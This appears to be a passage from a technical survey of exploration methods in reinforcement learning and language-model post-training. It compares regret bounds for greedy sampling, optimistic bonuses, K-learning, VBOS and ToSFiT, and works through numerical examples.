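Knowing that an estimate is uncertain helps less if the learner cannot tell ignorance from noise. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) tested this in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* using Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. An agent trains on some levels and then plays others. The agent does not know which level it is in, and similar screens can appear in levels that call for different play, so it cannot predict its future score exactly. Jiang and colleagues class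 this uncertainty as aleatoric.

The method, EDE, uses an ensemble of heads on a shared network. Each head predicts several quantiles of an action's total future reward, from a poor outcome to a good one. Differences between the heads' predictions for the same quantile measure epistemic uncertainty, while the spread between quantiles measures aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if there are two heads and two quantiles, and both heads predict 0 for a poor outcome and 1 for a good one, the variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one head instead predicts 0 for both outcomes and the other predicts 1 for both, the variance is still 0.25, but all of it is epistemic.

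In state $s$, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \varphi\, \hat\sigma_{\mathrm{epi}}(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the average prediction, $\hat\sigma_{\mathrm{epi}}$ is the epistemic standard deviation and $\varphi$ sets the amount of exploration. This is optimism, a common alternative to Thompson sampling that adds a bonus for uncertainty in place of a random draw.

On unseen levels, exploring with epistemic uncertainty alone did significantly better than exploring with epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty combined. Two earlier ensemble methods that did not separate them performed worse than a standard agent without an ensemble, although both do well on Atari games. EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. Part of this gain came from running parallel copies of the agent with different values of $\varphi$, and performance fell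 when either these copies or the exploration based on epistemic uncertainty was removed.

Exploration also helped agents handle situations they did not need to master during training. In a 5 × 5 grid, Jiang and colleagues trained simple agents to reach a goal from one corner and then started them from another. An agent that occasionally acted at random and one that received a bonus for rarely tried actions both learned the training route, but only the agent with the bonus could reliably find the goal from the new start.

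Unlike a language model in training, the agent in these games chooses among a few buttons and can return to similar states thousands of times, so its heads have plenty of data to learn the noise from. Still, the comparison shows that using an ensemble can be worse than not using one when the ensemble's disagreement mixes noise with ignorance.

### Logarithmic regret without an exploration bonus

The strongest theoretical results for simpler learners measure regret against the regularised optimum $\pi_\beta$ for the true rewards. The regularised regret after $T$ rounds is

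$$\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi_t) \bigr) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The second form follows from the identity used to prove that $\pi_\beta$ is optimal. In the two-answer example, a learner that knows both rewards and chooses B 27% of the time has no regularised regret, but its ordinary regret grows by 0.027 per round.

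In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that under this measure a learner needs neither optimism nor posterior sampling. In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and another from the reference policy, and a rater picks the better one. The algorithm then fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far and takes the regularised optimum for that function as its new policy. It is "greedy" because it uses the fitted rewards without adjusting them for uncertainty, though it still samples its answers at random.

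The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is among $\mathcal{N}$ candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regularised regret is then at most of order

$$e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta).$$

The eluder dimension $d$ measures how often new observations can contradict the predictions of a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Worst-case regret in ordinary bandits is of order $\sqrt{T}$, so regret that grows in proportion to $\log T$ is a large improvement.

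Part of the improvement comes from the shape of the regularised objective. Near its optimum, a small error in the rewards causes a loss proportional to the square of the error:

$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat r_t(a) - r(a))^2\bigr],$$

where the average is over answers from a policy between $\pi_t$ and $\pi_\beta$. In the two-answer example, overestimating the gap of 0.10 by 0.02 costs about 0.0004 per round, and overestimating it by 0.04 costs 0.0014, nearly four times as much. With enough data on every relevant answer, the squared error falls like $1/t$, and adding $1/t$ over $T$ rounds gives about $\log T$. In an ordinary bandit the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which falls only like $1/\sqrt{t}$ and adds up to about $\sqrt{T}$.

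The reference policy supplies the data. For rewards between 0 and 1, the closed form implies that every candidate optimum satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} \le e^{1/\beta}.$$

Any answer that the reference policy can give therefore keeps some probability, however wrong the estimate is. Every answer keeps at least 37% of its reference probability at β = 1, but this minimum falls to 0.0045% at β = 0.1, which is why the bound contains an exponential factor.

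The algorithm also gets some exploration free of charge. Half of its answers come directly from the reference policy, and the regret counts only the policy behind the other half. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse a learner without this help. It draws one answer from its current policy, sees a numerical score and refits its rewards by least squares. Its regularised regret is at most of order

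$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta}\, \log T\, \log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta),$$

with no eluder dimension. The proof compares the current policy with all earlier ones. Any two of them differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$ in the probability of any answer, so scores collected under old policies remain informative about the answers that matter now.

This theorem is consistent with the failure on the problem with one unknown action, because a regret bound that grows logarithmically with $T$ can still have a constant factor larger than the length of any training run. Rescaling that problem's rewards from the range −2 to 2 into the range 0 to 1 turns a β of 0.1 into 0.025, so the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ becomes $e^{80}$, about $10^{35}$. The bound easily allows a wait of 200,000 rounds.

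Wu and colleagues also cover learning from a fixed set of comparisons. The number needed then depends on a coverage coefficient $C$, which is large if the data rarely contain pairs of answers that the reference policy would produce. For an error of at most ε, their theorem for the usual preference model requires

$$m \ge \frac{6}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta + 1}\, C\, \frac{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

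With perfect coverage ($C = 1$), an error of 0.01 and $\mathcal{N}/\delta$ equal to a million, this gives about 170,000 comparisons at β = 1 and $10^{14}$ at β = 0.1. That many comparisons are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer.

In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with six possible answers and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with an exploration bonus, and the regret curves had very similar shapes. This setting is easy for a greedy learner because every policy it can use gives each answer at least 37% of its reference probability.

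### What an uncertainty bonus adds

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved logarithmic regret for an optimistic learner. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward, larger where the data leave more room for disagreement, and then adopts the regularised optimum for the raised rewards. Its regularised regret is at most of order

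$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, d\, \log(\mathcal{N}T).$$

The exponential factor is gone, and the proof needs no condition on how well the reference policy covers the answers.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for separate arms that shows how the bonus works. An arm with $n$ trials has its average reward raised by $\sqrt{2\log(TK/\delta)/n}$, up to a maximum of 1. In the two-answer example with $T$ = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, answer A averages 0.60 over 1,000 trials, so its raised reward is 0.76. If B averages 0.50 over 2 trials, its raised reward is 1, and it gets a probability of 92% at β = 0.1. If B still averages 0.50 after 1,000 trials, its raised reward is 0.66 and its probability falls back to 27%. The policy is still a regularised optimum, but for rewards that depend on the amount of evidence.

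The next table compares the factors that contain β. The last column shows roughly when the greedy bound of Wang, Hong and Wang is the smaller of the two bounds. For $K$ unrelated answers, the eluder dimension is about $K \log T$, so, ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller once $K$ exceeds roughly $e^{2/\beta}$.

| β | Factor in the greedy bound | Factor in the optimistic bound | Unrelated answers needed for the greedy bound to be smaller |
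|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 2 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 billion | 10 | 490 million |
| 0.04 | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 25 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

Wang, Hong and Wang conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and an explicit bonus does as the penalty weakens. A bound is useful only if it is well below $T$. At β = 0.1, neither bound would be that low for a language model if its possible answers were unrelated, and real learning depends on their being related. The bounds therefore give little reason to prefer greedy sampling at that β, although a language model has far more than 490 million possible answers, which would seem to favour it.

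### When only the top answer counts

Logarithmic regret may even understate how quickly a greedy learner finds the best answer. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that regularised regret is a demanding measure because the learner must get the probability of every answer right. Selecting an answer with the fitted reward model requires only that the model's top choice be correct. Kang therefore measures temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by taking the answer that the fitted model ranks highest.

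For the same kind of greedy learner, this regret totals less than a fixed constant however long training continues. With a fixed set of $n$ comparisons sampled from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially in $n$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, compared with about $1/\varepsilon$ for regularised regret.

The key assumption is that, for every prompt and every reward function the learner considers possible, the best answer beats all others by at least some fixed margin. This comparison includes only answers that the reference policy can produce. Small errors then leave the top choice unchanged, and the probability of a large error shrinks exponentially as data accumulate, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite. The proof also requires that the true reward function belong to the learner's class and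 that this class be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of functions can approximate all of it.

The constant again depends on β. The ratio of each policy to the reference policy is bounded, and converting data from one to the other introduces a factor of about $e^{8B/\beta}$ for pairwise comparisons, where $B$ is the largest absolute value of the centred reward. With $B = 1$, this factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and at least $10^{34}$ at β = 0.1.

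In Kang's simulations, with six possible answers and values of β between 1/3 and 1, the regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. To satisfy the margin condition, the program drew random problems until it found one in which the best answer led by at least 0.2 for all 20,000 contexts. It took 47 draws, so such a margin was unusual even with six answers. Many phrasings of a good reply differ so little in quality that a margin is hard to imagine. Choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal replies adds little regret, but without a margin the theorem no longer guarantees that the total regret stays bounded.

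### Many good arms

The results so far rely on the KL penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, identify a case where a learner has low ordinary regret without this penalty. They ask why GRPO works as well as it does without tracking epistemic uncertainty.

In their model, each of $m$ arms has an unknown success rate, drawn independently from the same distribution. Near the top, the share of arms with a success rate above $1-\varepsilon$ must be roughly proportional to ε. A uniform distribution satisfies this, with 5% of the arms succeeding more than 95% of the time. The learner tries every arm once and then uses Boltzmann exploration with a rising $\eta_t$. This is the rule that fails with two arms, yet its Bayesian regret here is at most of order

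$$m + \frac{T}{m},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With about $\sqrt{T}$ arms, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is nearly the best possible.

The first term comes mainly from trying every arm once, which gives a loss of about $m/2$ when success rates are uniform. The second comes from playing arms that are slightly worse than the best. An unlucky first score can still make the learner drop a good arm, but many others of similar quality remain. When the softmax rule picks an arm other than the current favourite, that arm is usually close to the best too.

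In simulations with 50,000 rounds, Thompson sampling did better than two simpler rules when there were few arms, but this reversed as the number of arms grew. With 20 arms, Thompson sampling had a regret of 102, compared with 604 for the softmax rule and 1,056 for a purely greedy rule. By 100 arms, the two simpler rules had caught up. A likely reason is that Thompson sampling explores too much when there are many untested arms. Under a uniform prior, the highest of 1,000 draws is almost always above 0.99, so Thompson sampling would rarely choose an arm with a proven success rate of 0.98 over 1,000 untested ones.

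Overman and Bayati also gave the learners a prior estimate of each arm's success rate. This resembles post-training, where the base model favours some answers before any reward arrives. With these estimates, the softmax rule no longer needed to try every arm once. The errors in the table's noisy estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Arms | Prior information about each arm | Regret of the softmax rule | Regret of Thompson sampling |
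|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 604 | 102 |
| 20 | Noisy estimate | 588 | 123 |
| 2,000 | None | about 2,000 | 2,148 |
| 2,000 | Noisy estimate | 174 | 1,166 |
| 2,000 | Accurate estimate | 77 | 908 |

Prior information is less reliable when there are few arms. Another variant multiplied the softmax weights by a fixed preference for arms with high prior ratings, much as a KL penalty uses a reference policy. With 20 arms and noisy estimates, its regret was 1,448, twice that of the softmax rule without the preference, because it kept choosing overrated arms.

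The benefit of many arms also depends on how many of them are good. Overman and Bayati varied the distribution of success rates so that near-perfect arms ranged from common to very rare. As such arms became rarer, the greedy rule's regret over 5,000 rounds rose ninefold with 50 arms, from 43 to 389, but only 2.3-fold with 400 arms, from 266 to 613.

Overman and Bayati describe the link to language models as a structural analogy. Their bandit has independent arms and no prompts. Their learner also keeps an average for each arm, while GRPO updates a shared network using only the answers it samples.

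### The conditions that divide the cases

All of these results depend on how likely the reference policy is to produce a good answer, but the effect of that probability on regret depends on β. Suppose that one answer has a reward of 1 and all others 0, and that the reference policy gives the good answer a probability of one in a billion. At β = 0.1, the regularised optimum gives it a probability of only about 2 in 100,000. A learner that never finds it therefore has a regularised regret of about 0.000002 per round, while its ordinary regret is almost 1 per round. At β = 0.01, the regularised optimum gives the good answer nearly all the probability, and a learner that misses it has a regularised regret of 0.79 per round. The greedy learner still samples from the reference policy until it finds the answer, which takes about a billion draws.

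So the choice of measure can decide whether a learner appears to succeed. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret might not have the best ordinary regret. Regularised regret is the natural measure for a developer who wants the final policy to stay close to the reference policy for its own sake. In a search for a new proof or molecule, staying close is only a means to finding one, so ordinary or simple regret is a better measure of success.

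Uncertainty estimates do not remove the need for a suitable reference policy. If the rare answer is one of billions that look equally untested, Thompson sampling is no more likely to pick it than any of the others. It gains an advantage when the scores of other answers provide information about the rare one. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that if a learner can reach answers only by sampling from a pre-trained model, that model must already cover near-optimal answers to some extent for active exploration to be computationally feasible.

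An early mistake loses less reward when a prompt has many good answers. If 5% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are near-optimal, a group of 64 has a 96% chance of containing at least one, and a learner that drops one good answer can soon find another. In the problem with one unknown action and in DeepSea, only one choice or path is worth finding. The policy can still collapse when there are many good answers and regret is low, because repeating a single correct answer loses no reward.

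Ji and colleagues find that regret scales differently on either side of a threshold in the penalty strength $\beta$, near $\sqrt{K/T}$ for $K$ separate arms and $T$ rounds. With 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.1. Above it, their optimistic learner has a regularised regret of order $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$. Below it, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, as in a bandit without a penalty. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds in both ranges, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

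The guarantee for greedy sampling is useful only with a much stronger KL penalty than recipes such as DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO use. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with β = 0.001, at which the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ in the bound has 869 digits, and DAPO has no penalty at all. The logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling therefore cannot explain why such training works. A more plausible explanation is that the base model already produces many good answers. On prompts where it rarely produces one, a learner without uncertainty estimates has no comparable guarantee.

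## Entropy-like objectives that include uncertainty

A learner can keep an entropy-like term and still account for epistemic uncertainty if the term's weight on each answer depends on how well the learner has tested that answer. The simplest version changes only the noise in Boltzmann exploration.

### Noise that shrinks with each answer's trials

Drawing an answer with Boltzmann probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise to every answer's average score and taking the highest total. The noise has to come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With a uniform reference policy, the regularised optimum for the average scores $\hat\mu(a)$ therefore amounts to the rule

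$$a_t = \arg\max_a \bigl( \hat\mu(a) + \beta Z_a \bigr),$$

where the $Z_a$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. The noise has the same scale β for every answer. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace β with $\sigma/\sqrt{N(a)}$, where $N(a)$ is the number of times the learner has tried the answer and σ is the noise level of a single score. This is the usual standard error of an average. They call the new rule Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration.

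For scores of 0 or 1, σ is at most 0.5. In the two-answer example, A has averaged 0.60 over 1,000 trials and B has averaged 0.50. If B has had 2 trials, its noise scale is 0.35 and the rule chooses B about 52% of the time. If B has had 1,000 trials, its noise scale is 0.016 and the rule chooses B about 0.2% of the time. With a constant β of 0.1, the probability of choosing B is 27% in both cases.

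Unlike the schedule that works for ordinary Boltzmann exploration, this rule requires no knowledge of the number of rounds $T$ or the gap $\Delta_i$ between the best arm and arm $i$. Its regret is at most of order

$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma^2 \log^2(T\Delta_i^2/\sigma^2)}{\Delta_i},$$

which is about one logarithmic factor above the best achievable. A guarantee remains even if the learner sets σ too low, though the bound then grows exponentially with the true noise variance.

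Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compared Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration with standard Boltzmann schedules for a million rounds on ten arms, one with a success rate of 0.51 and the rest with 0.50. Some standard schedules did reasonably well with lucky settings. When the researchers set the best arm's first 5,000 rewards to 0, every standard schedule failed to identify that arm, while Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration still performed well.

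The rule needs a count for every answer, so it is unsuitable for language models. Almost every possible answer has a count of zero, and the rule would treat a new answer as completely unknown even if it differed from a well-tested one only by a comma.

### K-learning

O'Donoghue's K-learning works with any belief about the rewards, so it can use evidence from similar answers, and it keeps the exponential form of the regularised optimum. In papers on K-learning, β is the inverse temperature, so a large β makes the policy nearly greedy, whereas a large KL coefficient keeps it close to the reference. The formulas below instead use the temperature τ = 1/β, which acts as an entropy coefficient.

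The inference view of reinforcement learning makes an answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward. O'Donoghue and colleagues start instead from the exponential of the true expected reward $r(a)$, which the learner does not know, and average it over the posterior. If the belief about $r(a)$ is normal with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$, the average is

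$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[ e^{r(a)/\tau} \mid D \right] = \exp\!\left( \frac{\mu(a)}{\tau} + \frac{s(a)^2}{2\tau^2} \right),$$

and rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives the policy

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\!\left( \frac{1}{\tau} \left[ \mu(a) + \frac{s(a)^2}{2\tau} \right] \right).$$

The second term in the square brackets is a bonus for uncertainty. After $n$ trials of action $a$, with noise standard deviation $\sigma$ and a wide prior, $s(a)^2$ is about $\sigma^2/n$, so the bonus is about $\sigma^2/(2\tau n)$ and falls as $n$ grows.

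Levine's exact inference favoured answers that could score high by luck, because it averaged the exponential over the possible scores of the next trial. K-learning instead averages over beliefs about the expected reward, and these beliefs narrow with more data. In the two-answer example, with τ = 0.1 and normal beliefs that have the same means and standard deviations as before, B has a bonus of 0.25 and a probability of 82% after 2 trials, compared with 0.001 and 27% after 1,000.

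O'Donoghue originally derived the method from a utility function that makes an agent value an uncertain quantity $X$ at $\tau \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{X/\tau}$, which is never below the mean of $X$. The agent seeks only epistemic risk, because $X$ is an expected reward rather than a noisy score. Replacing this value with the mean reward removes the bonus for uncertainty and gives soft Q-learning, the entropy-regularised method that does badly on the problem with one unknown action.

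At a fixed temperature, the policy would never settle on the best answer, so the temperature has to fall. For $K$ separate answers, one suitable schedule is

$$\tau_t = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 K (1 + \log t)}{4t \log K}}.$$

With two answers and σ = 0.5, the temperature is 0.10 in round 100 and 0.014 in round 10,000. Lowering the temperature also raises the bonus, which helps a good answer recover from an unlucky first score that could make ordinary Boltzmann exploration fail. By round 100, an answer that has failed in its only trial has a bonus of about 0.62, enough to overtake one that always scores 0.5. The Bayesian regret is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{TK \log K\,(1+\log T)}$, which matches the lower bound for bandits up to logarithmic factors.

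O'Donoghue and colleagues also bound the distance between K-learning and Thompson sampling. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{TS}}(a)$ be the posterior probability that answer $a$ is the best one, $\pi_K$ the K-learning policy, and $V_K = \tau \log \sum_a \exp(\mu(a)/\tau + s(a)^2/2\tau^2)$. For a bandit, their theorem gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{TS}} \,\|\, \pi_K) \le \frac{V_K - \mathbb{E}[\max_a r(a)]}{\tau}.$$

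This divergence would be infinite if K-learning gave zero probability to an answer that might be the best, so every such answer has some chance of being tried. The learner can choose τ in each round to minimise $V_K$. When B has been tried twice, the best τ is about 0.15, and the theorem's upper bound on the divergence is then 0.62 nats. The actual divergence is 0.16 nats, because K-learning chooses B 61% of the time and Thompson sampling 33%, under the same normal beliefs.

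### A separate bonus for each answer

K-learning uses one temperature for all answers. O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, let each answer have its own. Their derivation starts from the fact that learning that an answer is the best would raise anyone's estimate of its reward. For a normal belief, they bound how high the new estimate can be. If an answer has probability $P$ of being the best, then for any τ,

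$$\mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid a \text{ is best}] \le \mu(a) + \frac{s(a)^2}{2\tau} - \tau \log P.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\tau = s(a)/\sqrt{-2\log P}$, where it equals $\mu(a) + s(a)\sqrt{-2\log P}$. Averaging over which answer is best gives an upper limit on the expected reward of the best answer. Variational Bayesian optimistic sampling, or VBOS, chooses the policy that maximises this limit:

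$$\mathcal{V}(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a) \Bigl[ \mu(a) + s(a)\sqrt{-2 \log \pi(a)} \Bigr].$$

An ordinary entropy bonus gives the objective

$$\sum_a \pi(a) \Bigl[ \mu(a) + \alpha \bigl(-\log \pi(a)\bigr) \Bigr].$$

Both objectives add to each mean reward a bonus that grows as the answer becomes rarer. The entropy bonus is scaled by the same α for every answer, whereas the VBOS bonus is scaled by the answer's posterior standard deviation. The VBOS bonus also grows more slowly for very rare answers because it contains a square root.

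| Probability of the answer | Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | VBOS bonus after 2 trials ($s$ = 0.22) | VBOS bonus after 1,000 trials ($s$ = 0.016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

*SAGE* (2026) describes entropy bonuses as "a form of global smoothing", because they rescale the whole policy without favouring any region of it. VBOS smooths only where the learner is uncertain. If all the rewards were known, every $s(a)$ would be zero and the VBOS policy would always choose the best answer, whereas an entropy bonus would still spread probability over other answers.

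The next table gives B's probability under each method, again with normal beliefs. K-learning uses the value of τ that minimises $V_K$.

| Method | B after 2 trials | B after 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised optimum, β = 0.1 | 27% | 27% |
| K-learning | 61% | 3% |
| VBOS | 45% | 3% |
| Thompson sampling | 33% | 0.0003% |

Both approximations move away from B more slowly than Thompson sampling does. Under VBOS, B's share falls to about 0.01% once both answers have had 100,000 trials. O'Donoghue and Lattimore bound the regret that this extra exploration can cause. They call a policy optimistic if $\mathcal{V}(\pi)$ is at least the expected reward of the best answer, as it is for Thompson sampling and VBOS. When the prior and the noise are on a scale of 1, any learner that always uses optimistic policies has a Bayesian regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT \log K\,(1+\log T)}$. Fewer policies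 are optimistic as data accumulate, so a crude approximation may work early on but fail later.

VBOS also gives the learner explicit probabilities, so one can add a constraint or a preference by changing the objective. This is difficult with Thompson sampling, which draws an answer without calculating the probability of drawing it. A language model is an explicit distribution over answers, so $\mathcal{V}$ is a natural objective for training one.

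Tarbouriech and colleagues extend the same bound to multi-step problems. For fixed temperatures, the terms $s(a)^2/(2\tau) - \tau \log \pi(a)$ are an uncertainty bonus plus an ordinary entropy bonus with coefficient τ. Minimising over τ separately for each action in each state sets both bonuses, so nobody has to tune the entropy coefficient by hand.

*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives each token its own weight in models that handle images as well as text. Its regulariser is $\lambda \log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where λ depends on the model's epistemic uncertainty about the token. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary KL penalty. Raising λ for one token makes that token more probable if its current probability is below $1/e$ (about 37%) and less probable otherwise.

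### Fine-tuning a language model as Thompson sampling

Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, train a language model on the VBOS objective. Their method, ToSFiT, is for searches in which each evaluation is expensive, such as testing a new protein. Ordinary Thompson sampling can draw a reward function for such a search, but its second step, finding the function's maximum, is infeasible among the $20^{100}$ sequences of 100 amino acids. ToSFiT avoids this step by training the language model until its outputs are distributed approximately like Thompson samples.

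The reward estimates come from a Gaussian process, a belief about functions under which the rewards of any set of answers are jointly normal. ToSFiT uses its linear form. Each answer $x$ has a vector of features $\phi(x)$, its reward is $w^\top \phi(x)$ plus noise, and the belief about the weights $w$ is normal with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The estimate for any answer then has

$$\mu(x) = m^\top \phi(x), \qquad s(x)^2 = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x).$$

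An answer that nobody has evaluated can therefore have a small $s(x)$ if answers with similar features have already been evaluated. This solves the problem with counts, and the computation needed for an update depends on the number of features but not on the number of observations.

A run starts with 16 answers from the pre-trained model, whose rewards set the scale of the prior. Each round then has four steps:

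1. The Gaussian process updates its means and standard deviations with all rewards so far.
2. The language model writes 16 candidate answers.
3. A gradient step on $\mathcal{V}$ makes the better candidates more probable.
4. The experimenter evaluates one or more of the candidates and adds the results to the data.

Since the VBOS bonus depends on the policy, its gradient contains a small correction. Each candidate counts as if its reward were

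$$\mu(x) + s(x)\left( u - \frac{1}{u} \right), \qquad u = \sqrt{-2\log \pi(x)}.$$

Menet and colleagues subtract the other candidates' average from this value and divide the difference by a standard deviation. They prove that the result is equivalent to GRPO's advantage. The update has the same form as GRPO's, but it ranks candidates by predicted reward and uncertainty instead of observed scores. By default, 15 of the 16 candidates help train the policy without being evaluated.

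For an answer with a log probability of −100 nats, the factor $u - 1/u$ is about 14. A standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.70 to the predicted reward, and a standard deviation of 0.005 adds 0.07. A plain entropy bonus would add the same amount in both cases.

### The regret of an imperfect policy

For a search space $X$, the earlier VBOS bound grows with the square root of the number of answers and is useless for $20^{100}$ of them. Menet and colleagues prove that, when each reward has a prior standard deviation of at most 1, the expected regret satisfies

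$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(T)] \le \sqrt{C\, H\, T\, \gamma_T} + \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( \mathcal{V}_t(\tilde\pi_t) - \mathcal{V}_t(\pi_t) \bigr) \right].$$

Here $C$ depends on the noise, $H$ is the average entropy of the policy, and $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ observations can give about the rewards. With $d$ features, $\gamma_T$ is of order $d \log T$. $H$ is at most $\log |X|$, which is only 300 nats for the proteins.

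The last term measures how far the trained policy $\pi_t$ falls short of the exact VBOS policy $\tilde\pi_t$. If gradient training leaves the same gap in every round, this part of the bound grows linearly in $T$. Menet and colleagues conclude that the policy should start from a good pre-trained model and then change slowly.

The bound is more useful for design than for predicting the outcome of a particular run. For the protein experiment, with its 1,281 features and low noise level, the first term falls below one prior standard deviation per round only after more than a million rounds when $H$ and $\gamma_T$ take their largest possible values.

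### Three searches with ToSFiT

Menet and colleagues tested ToSFiT on three tasks, with 25 random seeds each, and measured the best reward found so far.

| Task | Language model | Reward | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to "How do I reset my password?" | Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B | Similarity to a hidden model answer | 256 entries of a text embedding |
| Heat-stable protein | ProtGPT2, 0.7 billion parameters | Negative of a standard instability index | Averaged ProtGPT2 embeddings |
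| Quantum circuit | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B or 7B | Negative energy of the state produced | 210 simple measurements of the state and a validity flag |

ToSFiT found better answers with fewer evaluations than seven other methods on all three tasks. The closest comparison is with soft actor-critic, which used the same Gaussian process and language model but replaced the VBOS bonus with a fixed entropy bonus. ToSFiT did better and had more stable diversity, even when soft actor-critic used the best of four coefficients from 0.01 to 10 for each task. A version with no bonus tended to collapse. These results support weighting the bonus by uncertainty, because ToSFiT and soft actor-critic otherwise had the same components.

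The extra computation was modest. On the protein task, each step took 1.08 seconds to generate 16 candidates, 0.21 seconds to fine-tune the model and a third of a millisecond to update the Gaussian process. Evaluating up to 16 proteins at once reduced the number of rounds but slightly increased the total number of evaluations.

Two further tests are consistent with the theory about the policy's starting point. On the quantum circuit task, results were much worse when the prompt omitted the number of qubits, and a model that started from a uniform distribution produced no valid code. On the password task, a high learning rate helped at first, but the model then lost its prior knowledge and stopped improving.

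The features made these tasks favourable to a linear reward model. In the password task, the reward is a cosine similarity between embeddings, and the features are part of the same embedding. In the circuit task, the energy is a weighted sum of nine measurements, and the features include eight of them. Like ensemble heads on a shared network, the Gaussian process cannot distinguish between answers with the same features. Menet and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on fixed features and suggest learning them during the search or replacing the Gaussian process with an ensemble.

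The rewards were also noise-free, so the experiments could not show how well ToSFiT separates epistemic uncertainty from noise. The amount of exploration depended on both the data and a multiplier that the researchers chose on a toy problem. They multiplied the fitted scale of the prior by 4 because a scale fitted to a few early observations can be too small and end exploration too soon.

### Uncertainty in the reference policy

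A KL penalty can also respond to missing data through its reference policy. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, study simulated robots that learn with a penalty towards a policy imitating an expert. In each situation, the reference is a normal distribution over movements with mean $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a trained policy with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\pi$, the divergence in one dimension is

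$$\log \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sigma_\pi} + \frac{\sigma_\pi^2 + (m - m_{\mathrm{ref}})^2}{2\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The reference's variance therefore sets the strength of the penalty in each situation. If the two means differ by 0.1, the difference adds 0.5 to the divergence when $\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 0.1 and 50 when $\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 0.01. Ideally, the reference would be narrow in situations that the expert demonstrated, so that the robot copies the expert there, and wide elsewhere, so that the robot explores.

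Neural networks trained on the demonstrations in the usual way had a small variance near the demonstrated situations, and it fell almost to zero farther away. The penalty was therefore strongest where the reference had no data and its suggested movements were poor. The penalty's gradient grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2$, so it can also become too large for stable training. When Rudner and colleagues held the reference's mean fixed and lowered its variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

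Their remedy is a Gaussian process reference, whose variance rises away from the demonstrations. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, the resulting policy reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, while the best earlier method needed four times as many.

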